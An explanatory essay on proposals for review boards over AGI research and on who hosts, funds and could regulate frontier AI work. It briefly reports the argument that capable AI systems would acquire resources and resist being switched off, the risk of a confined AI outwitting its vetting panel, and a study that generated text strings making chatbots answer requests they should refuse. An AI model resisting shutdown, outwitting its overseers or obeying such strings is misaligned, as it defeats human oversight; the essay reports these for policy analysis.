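# Where AGI Research Is Done and How Review Boards Could Oversee Its Safety

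## AGI research and the proposal to review it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Narrow AI does one kind of job, such as playing chess or finding misspellings. AGI research is work that aims to build AGI or might lead to it. Much of it now consists of building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies do most of this work, while universities, nonprofits and governments do or fund some.

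A project's host institution is the organisation that runs it and employs its researchers, though a different body may fund it or supply its computers. A research review board is a standing committee that examines a project before it starts and can approve it, require changes or refuse it. Universities have long had such boards for experiments on people. Since at least 2004, a few writers have wanted something similar for research that could harm people far outside the laboratory, and some of them had AGI in mind.

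A drug trial that goes wrong mostly harms the volunteers who took the drug, but the worry about AGI is that the harm would reach people who had never heard of the project. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the field by Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), lays out the reasoning. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and a system can't reach its goal if someone has switched it off. A capable system will therefore tend to acquire resources and protect itself, whatever its makers built it to do. Its makers will also struggle to write down everything people value, so the goal they give it will probably leave out something important. Because software is easy to copy and can spread through networked machines, one group's mistake can affect everyone, even if neither the owners nor the machine are malicious. Any remedy must also meet a hard standard, because making some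 AGIs safe is not enough if others are free to do great damage.

Many people have rejected the argument. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Whitby, who saw no particular motivation for AGIs to act against people, and McDermott, who pointed out that there are no good examples of algorithms that can improve without limit. They reply that an AGI need not be vastly cleverer than people to be dangerous, since the ability to copy itself could already give it great economic and political influence. The dispute is still open, but a review board is justified as long as the argument is plausible enough to warrant looking at the work before it starts.

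### Yampolskiy and Fox's proposal

The best-known version of this proposal for AI dates from 2012. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox argue that AGI research "without careful safety design in advance" is unethical, and that AI research should have review boards like those for medical research. Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Fox was a research associate at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

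Yampolskiy and Fox propose that a board of AI experts, with extra training in the ethics of advanced AI, sort each research proposal into one of two classes. Narrow AI work, such as mail sorting and spellchecking, would go ahead, and they regard it as "certainly ethical". The board would restrict work that might lead to a full, flexible AGI, with measures ranging from supervision and funding limits to a partial or complete ban. It would encourage research on safety measures for AGI, provided the risks of that research are in proportion to its likely benefits.

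Yampolskiy and Fox give little more detail than this. They don't say who appoints the experts, what a proposal must contain, or what happens to a researcher who never submits one. In *Regulation and AI Risk*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, Kaj_Sotala, Niremetal and John_Maxwell complain that several advocates of regulating AI research have been vague on the details.

The review process depends mostly on the sorting step, which looks less reliable now than it did in 2012. Sotala and Yampolskiy use the division between narrow AI and AGI only "for the sake of simplicity", and they report Goertzel and Pitt's objection that no clear line exists and that attempts to draw one have failed. A frontier model can correct spelling, but it can also write software and solve mathematical problems, so the use described in a research proposal is a poor guide to what else the system will be able to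 do. A board that sorted by intended use would let many projects through with little scrutiny, while one that sorted by what a system might become would have to treat every frontier model as possible AGI.

Yampolskiy and Fox had a second reason for review, which later discussions of safety boards tend to leave out. An AGI modelled on the human mind might be able to suffer, in which case some experiments on it would be wrong for the same reason that some experiments on people are. A board acting on this concern would protect the AGI, much as a medical board protects human subjects, rather than protect people from extinction.

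### The two precedents

Yampolskiy and Fox base their case on two examples from the history of science. One is the institutional review board (IRB), a committee that protects the people studied in research. IRBs have overseen medical and social research at American universities since the 1970s. Yampolskiy and Fox judge that these boards have "proven able to regulate experimental practices" despite criticism and limited formal power to enforce their decisions.

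The other is the Asilomar conference of 1975, at which biologists drew up rules for research on recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. The rules set standards for containing hazardous material in laboratories and prohibited certain experiments, including the cloning of pathogens. A laboratory could get ahead of its rivals by ignoring the rules, but Yampolskiy and Fox say that the scientific community has largely kept to them.

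Neither precedent closely matches AGI research. The IRB offers a usable procedure, in which a committee reads proposals one at a time, but the people it protects are identifiable and have usually agreed to take part. Asilomar dealt with the right sort of hazard, something that could escape the laboratory and hurt strangers, but it produced a set of rules, and the scientists bound by them had written them. The legal scholar Edward Parson, in *The Big One* (2007), calls the Asilomar guidelines voluntary self-regulation. That matters for AGI because, as Sotala and Yampolskiy warn, rules may fail if developers think the danger is overblown and obey only the letter. Asilomar's good record comes from a profession that was already worried, so it is weaker evidence of what a board could impose on one that wasn't.

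### A federal board and a treaty

Sotala and Yampolskiy set two other schemes beside the university-style board. Both give the reviewers much more power.

Richard Posner, then a US appeals court judge, made the earlier proposal in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). Under a new law, a federal catastrophic risks assessment board would review research projects in dangerous fields and forbid any that it found to pose an undue risk to human survival. Unlike reviewers under Yampolskiy and Fox's plan, the board would only have to decide whether a project's risk was too great, not what kind of research it was.

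One of Posner's main examples was a particle accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Physicists had considered whether its collisions might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the matter around it until the Earth became a dense sphere about 100 metres across. Most experts thought this extremely unlikely. Posner objected that physicists were judging the safety of physics experiments. He argued, in a passage quoted in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), that "career concerns can influence judgment in areas of scientific uncertainty", and that scientists can be as overconfident as anyone else.

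Posner did not design the board with AGI in mind. The book sets superintelligent machines aside because, as Parson reports, Posner thought they were decades of scientific advance away. The board was also not a finished plan. Stone (2005) notes in *Anti-Prognostication* that Posner offered the book's policy responses as hypothetical, for discussion rather than immediate action.

The lawyer Grant Wilson went further in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (2013), proposing a single international treaty to cover bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. Its central institution would be a permanent expert body of scientists, lawyers, officials and civil society representatives. If the available data gave "reasonable grounds for concern" that a technology's risk exceeded the acceptable level, the treaty would require every member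 state to regulate the technology, or even prohibit it until researchers knew more. The technology's proponents would then have to rebut the concern before continuing. This reverses the usual burden of proof, which requires objectors to show that harm is likely.

Wilson's proposal supplies much of the detail that Yampolskiy and Fox leave out. Laboratories above a certain threshold of danger would register internationally, report any regulated work they were doing or planning, and open their records to inspectors. Government and private projects would face the same rules. States could overturn the experts' decisions only by a majority or two-thirds vote. Even when nobody could estimate the probability of harm, the experts could require inexpensive precautions against the worst case. Wilson's example is an approved failsafe in any superintelligent AI that controls weapons.

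Like Posner, Wilson distrusts scientists as judges of their own work and uses a collider as the example. CERN, the European physics laboratory, built the Large Hadron Collider, and its own scientists wrote almost all of the safety reports on it. Opponents' lawsuits failed. A US appeals court held that the plaintiff had no standing because the destruction of the Earth was too speculative an injury. Wilson concludes that ordinary courts cannot handle dangers of very low probability and very high consequence. This is a fair argument for a specialised body, whether or not the collider was dangerous.

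Wilson considered only bioengineering an immediate catastrophic risk and AI a future one, but the argument has since shifted to AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article in the *Michigan Journal of International Law*, argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI, and that existing initiatives address issues such as consumer safety and privacy but not the threat to human survival.

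### What a review board takes for granted

These schemes differ in scale, but they all assume that a written proposal exists before the work begins, that a host institution can refuse it, and that reviewers can recognise danger in advance. None of these assumptions is reliable, even in the fields the proposals drew on. Later sections test each one against the way AGI research is done.

A review board that relies on written proposals may never receive one to build AGI. An earlier committee that reviewed a possible catastrophe at least had a definite event to consider, the upgrade of an accelerator. In the 1970s some physicists wondered whether the Bevalac, a new accelerator complex at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, might create an abnormal form of nuclear matter that would swallow the Earth. According to Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific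 Risks*, the laboratory's review committee met in private and reported in May 1979, about five years after the first experiments with light nuclei and two years before the upgrade, which allowed collisions of much heavier ones. Its report was one page long, and when Kapusta later asked for a copy, the director's office could find no record of it. AGI may not involve such a distinct event. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect that firms will keep making AI more flexible because flexible systems are cheaper to put to new tasks, and that this may eventually lead to AGI.

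The power to refuse a project is clearest at a university, which employs the researchers and can withhold permission. Posner would give the final decision to a federal board and Wilson to a treaty body acting through states, but an order from either would still have to bind whoever runs the project. This is simple enough for colliders, which Parson observes are so large and expensive that the decision to build one is plainly under public control. A frontier model is expensive too, but a company may pay for it. That company is then both host and funder, so the organisation best placed to refuse the project also wants the result. An outside board would need some power over the company and its competitors, or restraint might give the lead to somebody else.

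Recognising danger in advance is the hardest of the three, and Parson shows why by reworking Posner's own arithmetic. Posner put the benefits of the Brookhaven collider at $250 million a year, which left a net gain of about $400 million over its life before counting any risk of catastrophe. He valued the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion, counting six billion deaths at a deliberately low $50,000 each and doubling the total to allow for future generations. With a one in ten million chance of disaster each year, the expected loss is $60 million a year, or roughly $500 million over ten years after discounting. That leaves a net loss of about $100 million, and a board following this method would forbid the project. With the upper limit from CERN's assessment, one in 500 million a year, the expected loss drops to about $10 million and the same collider passes easily. In *Thinking about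 the indeterminate* (2005), a review of Posner's book, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked how anyone can know that society is doing too little about some of these risks and too much about others if nobody knows how big they are.

The Brookhaven and CERN assessors could set an upper limit on the probability of disaster because cosmic rays have bombarded the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. AGI has no comparable natural record. Yampolskiy and Fox would ideally want a mathematical proof that a self-improving system will keep safe goals, but they concede that the theory of the time could not provide one. They also discuss a panel of experts that would vet the questions people put to a confined AI. They say this vetting could reduce the risk while the system remained below human level, but could not guarantee safety once the system was clever enough to outwit the panel.

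## Where AGI research is done

Anyone who wants an AGI project reviewed has to know whose project it is. That usually means identifying the employer (the host institution), the funder, the computer supplier and the legal home. The legal home is the country or state whose law governs the organisation, and the form the organisation takes there, such as a company, charity or public university.

When a professor and two students write code on their department's own machines, the university is their employer, computer supplier and legal home, and only the money comes from elsewhere. Yampolskiy and Fox's board fits that arrangement best. In frontier research, these roles are split among different organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic employ their researchers but own very little of the hardware those researchers use, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research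 organisation that tracks AI models and the computers behind them. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. The hardware can pass through several leases before it reaches the company that uses it. For one data centre in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI's database of AI supercomputers records an expected arrangement in which Oracle leases the machines and subleases them to Microsoft, which rents them to OpenAI.

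Some AI labs rent computing power from their rivals. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and part of its successor. The price is up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Some laboratories are hard to classify by country or legal form. DeepMind is based in London but has an American parent, Google, so two governments can claim some authority over it. OpenAI has had both nonprofit and for-profit parts, so it is classified as a charity or a company depending on which part one looks at.

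The most common mistake is probably to confuse a project's funder with its host. A university project with a grant from DARPA, the US military's research agency, is still a university project, and its researchers may be doing basic science that isn't aimed at any weapon. Each of the four bodies could in principle require a safety review, but only the employer is sure to know what the researchers are doing day to day.

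### The surveys of 2017 and 2020

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first list of AGI projects and their hosts compiled with risk and policy in mind. It identified 45 projects in 30 countries. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a US think tank, worked entirely from published material. According to GCRI, he drew on 11 earlier technical surveys, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of AGI conference papers, two online lists and extensive Google searches.

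Three years later, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the exercise in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* and found 72 projects in 37 countries. They also used suggestions from readers of the first survey and searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, where programmers share code. A project could count towards several countries because the survey recorded the locations of partner institutions and branch offices as well as where the project's leaders worked. Twenty of the 72 projects were multinational, and six of those operated in both the United States and China.

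The list included projects that said they were working towards AGI, and projects that were trying to build something that people regard as AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence. Each project also needed some public activity in the previous three years, though a blog post was enough, even if it reported no progress. Fitzgerald and colleagues kept a separate list of groups that announced an interest in AGI and then showed little further activity.

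The survey's definition excluded projects that did only deep learning unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, is the technique behind today's frontier models. Fitzgerald and colleagues left these projects out because there were too many to survey individually and they would have far outnumbered everything else. In 2020 experts also disagreed about whether deep learning could ever lead to AGI. But today's most general systems came from the category that the survey mostly excluded. OpenAI and DeepMind were included because they said they wanted to build AGI, while a company that did identical work but called it product development would have been left out.

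The survey sorted hosts by type, and went back to recount 2017 with the better search methods:

| Type of host | 2017, projects found at the time | 2017, recounted in 2020 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Academic institution | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Company with public shares | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Nonprofit | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Government | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| No institution | 2 | 4 | 7 |
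| All projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |

(The columns add up to slightly more than the totals because a few projects had two kinds of host. The first column uses the 2020 survey's rules for classifying hosts.)

The number of private-company AGI projects rose modestly, from 32 in 2017 to 39 three years later. The two surveys' original counts, 11 and 39, show a much larger rise, mostly because the first survey missed projects that the second found. Fitzgerald and colleagues used Crunchbase, where small firms are easier to find than in academic journals, and found 21 more private-company projects that had been active in 2017. They offer two explanations for the remaining rise: AGI work may have become profitable in the short term, or AI in general may have become fashionable.

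The academic decline, from 21 to 15, doesn't have this problem, because the wider search hardly changed the 2017 figure. It seems to have happened mostly because project leaders left. One retired, another went into industry and others moved to different AI work, and a small university project often has nobody to carry it on when its leader leaves. Government projects could also depend on one person. A project at DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's main defence research agency, was in the 2017 survey but had apparently stopped by 2020, after its leader left.

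Baum concluded in 2017 that review boards had an important role because many projects were academic. The 2020 survey made the same point less strongly, since the academic share had shrunk, and called more urgently for attention to how companies govern themselves. Academic projects had also done the least about safety, so university review boards could still be useful.

### Why a count of projects misleads

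Fitzgerald and colleagues also recorded each project's size, because a list of projects gives a program that one enthusiast maintains on GitHub the same weight as DeepMind. They classed projects with about five or fewer full-time staff as small and those with about 50 or more as large. The largest projects were over 100 times the size of the smallest. The researchers suggested that policymakers might do well to concentrate on large projects.

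Staff numbers were also a poor guide. The four largest projects in 2020 were DeepMind, OpenAI and two efforts in Lausanne, Switzerland, to simulate the brain (Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project). Only DeepMind and OpenAI went on to build frontier models. Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek were not on the list because they did not exist yet. Lists of institutions go out of date quickly in this field, so a review board whose remit named particular ones would have gone out of date too.

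A count still shows how many institutions would need a board if every host had to have one, but it can't show how much of the research those boards would see. The best available measures for that are the models people release, which reflect output, and the computing power they use, which reflects resources.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), lists 95 notable models released in 2025. Companies produced 87 of them (92%) on their own, universities produced one, companies and universities produced five jointly, and two had other origins. The list is a selection made by hand by Epoch AI, which picks models for advancing the state of the art, for historical significance or for being widely cited. It probably undercounts academic models that few people noticed, but that can hardly explain a ratio of 87 to one.

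Several universities appear in the AI Index's ranking of organisations for 2025, including Tsinghua University in Beijing with four models and the University of Illinois with three. Only one model that year came from academia alone, so most of these must have been collaborations, in which a company probably supplied the computers. The gap between universities and companies was smaller over the whole period from 2014 to 2025. Stanford and Tsinghua each had 26 notable models and Carnegie Mellon had 25, compared with 29 for the chip maker Nvidia, though Google had 191.

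Companies also hold most of the computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that their share of the computing capacity of the world's AI supercomputers rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell below 20%. Many of the leading early machines, such as Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, were public. By Epoch AI's figures, public capacity grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, but private capacity grew by a factor of 2.7. At those rates, the ratio of private to public capacity rises by half each year. If the trend continued, companies would have close to 90% by the end of 2026.

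These are shares of all AI computing, much of which has nothing to do with AGI. Epoch AI estimates that the five US frontier model developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to smaller language-model companies, people running open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download), and uses such as biology, robotics and choosing what appears in Instagram feeds. It is therefore defensible to say that a few companies have nearly all the computing that goes into building the most capable general models, but not that they control nearly all AI computing.

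Even inside those companies, only part of the computing goes to research. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between serving customers and doing research and development. Most of the research portion, at least in 2024, went to experiments rather than to the final training runs that produce finished models. A search for AGI research that looked only for enormous training runs would therefore have missed most of this research computing.

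### The companies

The AI Index lists 19 notable models from OpenAI in 2025, more than from any other organisation. Google had 12, Anthropic seven, xAI five and Meta three. These are also the five companies whose computing use Epoch AI has estimated. It measures this in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a standard AI processor) that would have the same peak speed.

| Developer | Computing used, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Who supplies it |
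|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Cloud companies, including Microsoft and Oracle |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Cloud companies, mainly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own data centres |

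The ranges are widest for Google and Meta because nobody outside those companies knows how they divide their machines. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, but it says about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which serves paying customers as well as businesses using Google's own models. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind gets somewhat less than half of the total. DeepMind may therefore have used about as much computing as OpenAI, although counting everything Google owned would have put it far ahead.

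Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. A rule that applied to these five companies as suppliers of computing power would affect most frontier projects, including many run by other organizations.

China is the other main location. It produced 30 notable models in 2025 to America's 50, and South Korea came third with five. Alibaba, an internet retailer and cloud company, had 11. DeepSeek had four, ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai three each, MiniMax two, and Baidu and Ant Group one each. It is much less clear how much computing these Chinese companies have. Epoch AI (2026) covers only US developers so far, mostly because its researchers know the American industry better. It believes the five developers in the table had the most computing in the world in 2025 and 2026.

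Several of the Chinese names are young companies, and so are some American ones missing from the AI Index's 2025 ranking of 20 organisations. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. The ranking counts models, so it misses companies that spend years on research before releasing anything. The 2020 survey's method, despite its faults, would have found Safe Superintelligence by its name.

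Companies are also revealing less about what they are doing. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their most resource-intensive models, the amount of training data or the length of training. Outsiders can usually establish that a project exists and which company runs it, but they can only estimate what it consists of unless the company gives someone access.

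### Governments as hosts and as funders

GCRI's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* found no large government AGI project, military or civilian. Nine of the 72 projects had a military connection, but the survey counted any connection, including a grant for basic research. Many of the nine were American university groups funded by DARPA or a similar agency. The survey concluded that governments might matter mainly as regulators of private research.

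That now needs some revision, at least for the United States. In November 2025 the White House announced the Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy. The mission aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The department owns the country's national laboratories, so it hosts and funds the research and supplies the computers. It now describes its goal as "Super Intelligence (SI) for science".

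Most Genesis Mission projects apply AI to a particular science. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) describes a simulation of a fusion device, a database of RNA structures for training models, a system for managing geothermal reservoirs and a platform for running particle accelerators automatically. Los Alamos and Sandia, two laboratories best known for nuclear weapons, lead 13 Genesis projects, but Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*, lists their subjects as including fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. A survey that relied on the programme's description of itself would wrongly count most of it as research on superintelligence.

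One part, a consortium called ModCon led by Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, comes closer to AGI research. It will "build and deploy self-improving AI models" for use across many sciences. This may mean only that the models retrain as new experimental data arrive, or it may mean something closer to the self-improving systems that worried Yampolskiy and Fox. A reviewer would want to read the full proposal before deciding.

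ModCon also works with industry. The Department of Energy's *ModCon* (2026), a set of slides on the consortium, lists "industry contributions and co-design" along with the department's own data and supercomputers. The Department of Energy (2026) has worked with a start-up, Arcee, on Genesis-Science-1, its first open-weight model for scientific research. Argonne has its own language model, AuroraGPT, and Business Wire reports that the laboratory offers it to researchers alongside models from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

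The department mostly funds universities. Its first round of Genesis awards, in July 2026, went to 278 projects. Universities led 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The winners also get time on the national laboratories' supercomputers and access to AI models from the department's industry partners. In October the department added 12 larger awards, including one to an MIT-led team studying the physics of quarks. On that project, the university is the employer, the federal government pays and can supply the supercomputers, and a company may well have made the underlying model.

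The sums look large until one sets them beside what companies spend. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, or about $137 million a day. On that scale:

- The 12 Genesis awards of October 2026, worth $159 million, would cover a little over one day.
- The $96 million for early-career researchers that Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, reports from the same week would cover about 17 hours.
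- The entire Genesis Mission, which Washenko (2026), in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, describes as drawing on several federal agencies, would last about five weeks.

Some of the Genesis money may not be new. Zhang notes reports that the department has been diverting funds from its other research to the programme, but Darío Gil, who leads the programme, disputes them.

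Older programmes have broadly similar budgets. In 2018 DARPA announced its AI Next campaign, with more than $2 billion to spend over several years. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, put $140 million into seven new AI institutes in 2023. In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI. That amount would pay for about half a day of OpenAI's computing. The programme looks for mathematical guarantees that an AI system will behave safely, which is close to the proof Yampolskiy and Fox wished for.

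The European Union has acted more as a supplier of computing power. It paid for much of the Human Brain Project, partly in the hope of reviving the European economy. Its newer plan is for "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 H100 equivalents each, where companies and researchers could train frontier models. The European think tank interface describes a plan for five of them and a €20 billion fund to cover about a third of each site's capital cost. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* reports that by November 2026 the plan had grown to seven, at about €30 billion. Seven sites of the minimum size would have 700,000 H100 equivalents in total, about 40% of what OpenAI alone was using a year earlier.

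In 2017, China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, ran two of the projects in the 2020 survey, both modelled on the brain. Total Chinese public spending is hard to estimate because provinces, cities and state-backed investment funds all contribute. Judging by released models, though, companies do the frontier work in China, as they do in America.

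This comparison of budgets is limited because public money pays mostly for people and ideas, while the companies spend heavily on chips and electricity, and a cheap idea can matter a great deal. Still, no public research programme described here comes near the leading companies in its ability to afford training a frontier model from scratch.

### What universities and nonprofits still do

A few institutions outside industry still train general models. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, makes the Olmo series. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters because its training data was carefully selected and cleaned. Switzerland's federal institutes of technology in Lausanne and Zurich and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an openly documented language model, in September 2025.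 Both groups publish far more about how they built their models than the large companies do, which would give reviewers more information to examine.

Most university groups don't attempt this. Some invent methods, which companies then use at a scale the inventors couldn't afford. In 2023, researchers at Stanford published direct preference optimisation, a simpler way of training a model to give the kind of answers people prefer. Other groups build tests. SWE-bench, developed at Princeton the same year, tests whether a model can fix real software faults, and AI companies soon began to quote their scores on it. Others research safety, often by looking for ways to get around a model's safeguards. In 2023, a team that included researchers at Carnegie Mellon showed that a computer could generate strings of text that made several companies' chatbots answer requests they were supposed to refuse.

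Modifying open-weight models complicates a review board's job more than any other work, because a group that could never train a frontier model can download a strong one and alter it. In early 2025, a Stanford-led team further trained an open model from Alibaba on only 1,000 worked examples to make it reason longer before answering. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, and the resulting model, s1, beat an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model on competition mathematics.

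Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put open models four months behind the best closed ones in the first part of 2026. A university project can therefore work close to the frontier with a tiny budget and, by the standards of the table above, almost no computing. The host university may be the only one of the four bodies able to notice. The grant might cover a dozen other things, the chips might belong to a cloud company with millions of them, and Alibaba did not need to know that anyone at Stanford had downloaded its model.

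## Who can require a project to be reviewed

To require a review, a person or organisation needs power over the people doing the work, which usually comes from money, employment or the law. A funder can set conditions only on its own grants. An employer can set rules only for its own staff, but those rules apply whoever pays for the work. A statute can bind every organisation in a country, though the recent American ones on AI apply only to very large models.

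### Funders

Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme, has a budget of more than €90 billion for 2021 to 2027 and puts its applicants through an ethics review that covers AI. Applicants first fill in Horizon Europe's *Ethics Issues table* (2026), which has yes-or-no questions on subjects such as human embryos, animals and personal data. They must also state whether the project involves "the development, deployment and/or use of Artificial Intelligence". Those who answer yes must explain whether this could raise concerns about human rights and values, and how they will address any concerns. A team that only downloads somebody else's model has to answer too because, according to EU Grants' *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021), the way people use an AI system can change its ethical character.

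Scientific evaluators next judge the AI's "technical robustness" as part of the proposal's score for excellence, according to a presentation on the programme's ethics rules by Karatzas (2022). Robustness includes resistance to attack, a fallback plan, general safety, accuracy and reliability. Two ethics experts then read each shortlisted proposal in full, unless an earlier check found no ethical issues in it. According to the European Commission's *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2022), they can clear the proposal, require the team to appoint an ethics adviser or board, recommend checks while the project is running, or send a difficult case for a longer assessment. These reviews take place before the Commission signs the grant agreement, when it can still withhold the funding.

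This is fairly close to what Yampolskiy and Fox wanted, but the questions are poorly suited to AGI. A system that reliably does something dangerous could score well on robustness. A team trying to build a self-improving agent ticks the same box as a team using a chatbot to sort survey answers, so reviewers learn the difference only if the applicants describe it or an expert notices it.

American and British funders ask for less. The US National Science Foundation won't pay for research on people until an IRB has approved it, so some of its grants already depend on a review, but it has no such condition for dangerous AI. The rules on generative AI that it issued in 2023 and 2024 dealt with writing and judging proposals. Applicants should disclose their use of generative AI, and reviewers must not upload proposals to unapproved tools. The foundation has also paid for research on AI safety,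 but this doesn't check whether the other projects it funds are safe.

UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, is closer to the European approach. Its standard application has a section where applicants discuss the ethical issues in their project and how they will carry it out responsibly, and the ordinary peer reviewers read the answer. As of 2025, though, neither funder asked all applicants a standard question about AI that might escape human control or help somebody cause mass casualties. Adding one would take little effort, and Stanford already makes some of its internal AI grants depend on a review of the project's risks to society.

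### Universities and company boards

A university can require review even when no funder does, because as the employer it can make staff get approval for any class of work it chooses. Dublin City University's *Guiding Questions for Self-Assessment on Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research* (2024) contains five yes-or-no questions for researchers, based on the EU checklist, and refers them to guidance from the university's research ethics committee. Adapting the checklist like this can extend it to researchers without EU funding, although it began as a condition of that funding.

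A company's directors can order a review of any of its projects, set up a committee with the power to stop projects, and dismiss a chief executive who ignores the committee. Outsiders usually can't make them do any of this, and directors who create a committee can also abolish it.

A company's founding document can limit its directors' choices slightly. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's for-profit company became one in 2025. Directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit, which gives them a legal defense if they delay a profitable model because it seems unsafe, but doesn't oblige them to commission a review. Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders with a substantial stake, usually 2% of the shares, can sue over a failure to strike that balance, but members of the public who might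 be harmed by an accident can't.

OpenAI also promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The charter names no committee to decide when a project is that close.

Formal authority can also fail when directors use it. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which controlled the company, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats. A safety committee that tried to stop a popular project could face the same threat, although this dispute wasn't about the review of a particular project. OpenAI later made an agreement with California's attorney general that covers the powers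 of its safety committee, a rare case of a company promising an outsider that such a committee will exist.

### China's review committees

China has a review law, which requires a reviewer to approve a project before work can go ahead. California and New York have disclosure laws, which let a developer go ahead once it has published or filed the required documents, even if they describe something alarming.

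China's general rules took effect on 1 December 2023. The science ministry issued them with nine other bodies, including a committee of the Central Military Commission. The rules apply to universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies, according to *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Any of these organizations that works in a field such as medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if its research touches sensitive ethical areas. The committee must review projects with human subjects, as an IRB does, but also projects without them that might endanger health, the environment or public order.

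The procedure would be familiar to a university researcher anywhere:

1. The project's leader assesses the ethical risks and, if the project falls within the rules, applies to the committee with a research plan, an account of the risks and an emergency plan.
2. The committee has at least seven members, some of them from outside the organisation. At least five must attend the meeting, and two-thirds of those present must agree on the decision.
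3. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, demand changes or refuse it.
4. It looks at approved projects again, normally at least once a year, and can suspend or end them.

Seven kinds of research also need a second review by a panel of experts that the government convenes. Three of them involve AI: systems combining people and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; algorithms that can mobilise public opinion; and highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations where safety or health is at risk.

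The rules also have an unusual requirement for projects within their scope that have foreign partners. Before starting, these projects must pass the ethics reviews that the partners' countries prescribe. This could matter for the six AGI projects that Fitzgerald and colleagues found operating in both China and the United States, but only where the other country prescribes a review.

Ten Chinese government departments later adopted rules specifically for AI on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026). They took effect when the government issued them on 3 April. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) has an unofficial translation. Applicants must now explain their algorithms, their data sources and how they will test the system. An organisation without an adequate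 committee must send the project to an outside "service centre". Researchers who belong to no organisation must do the same, so on paper the rules cover even hobbyists working alone.

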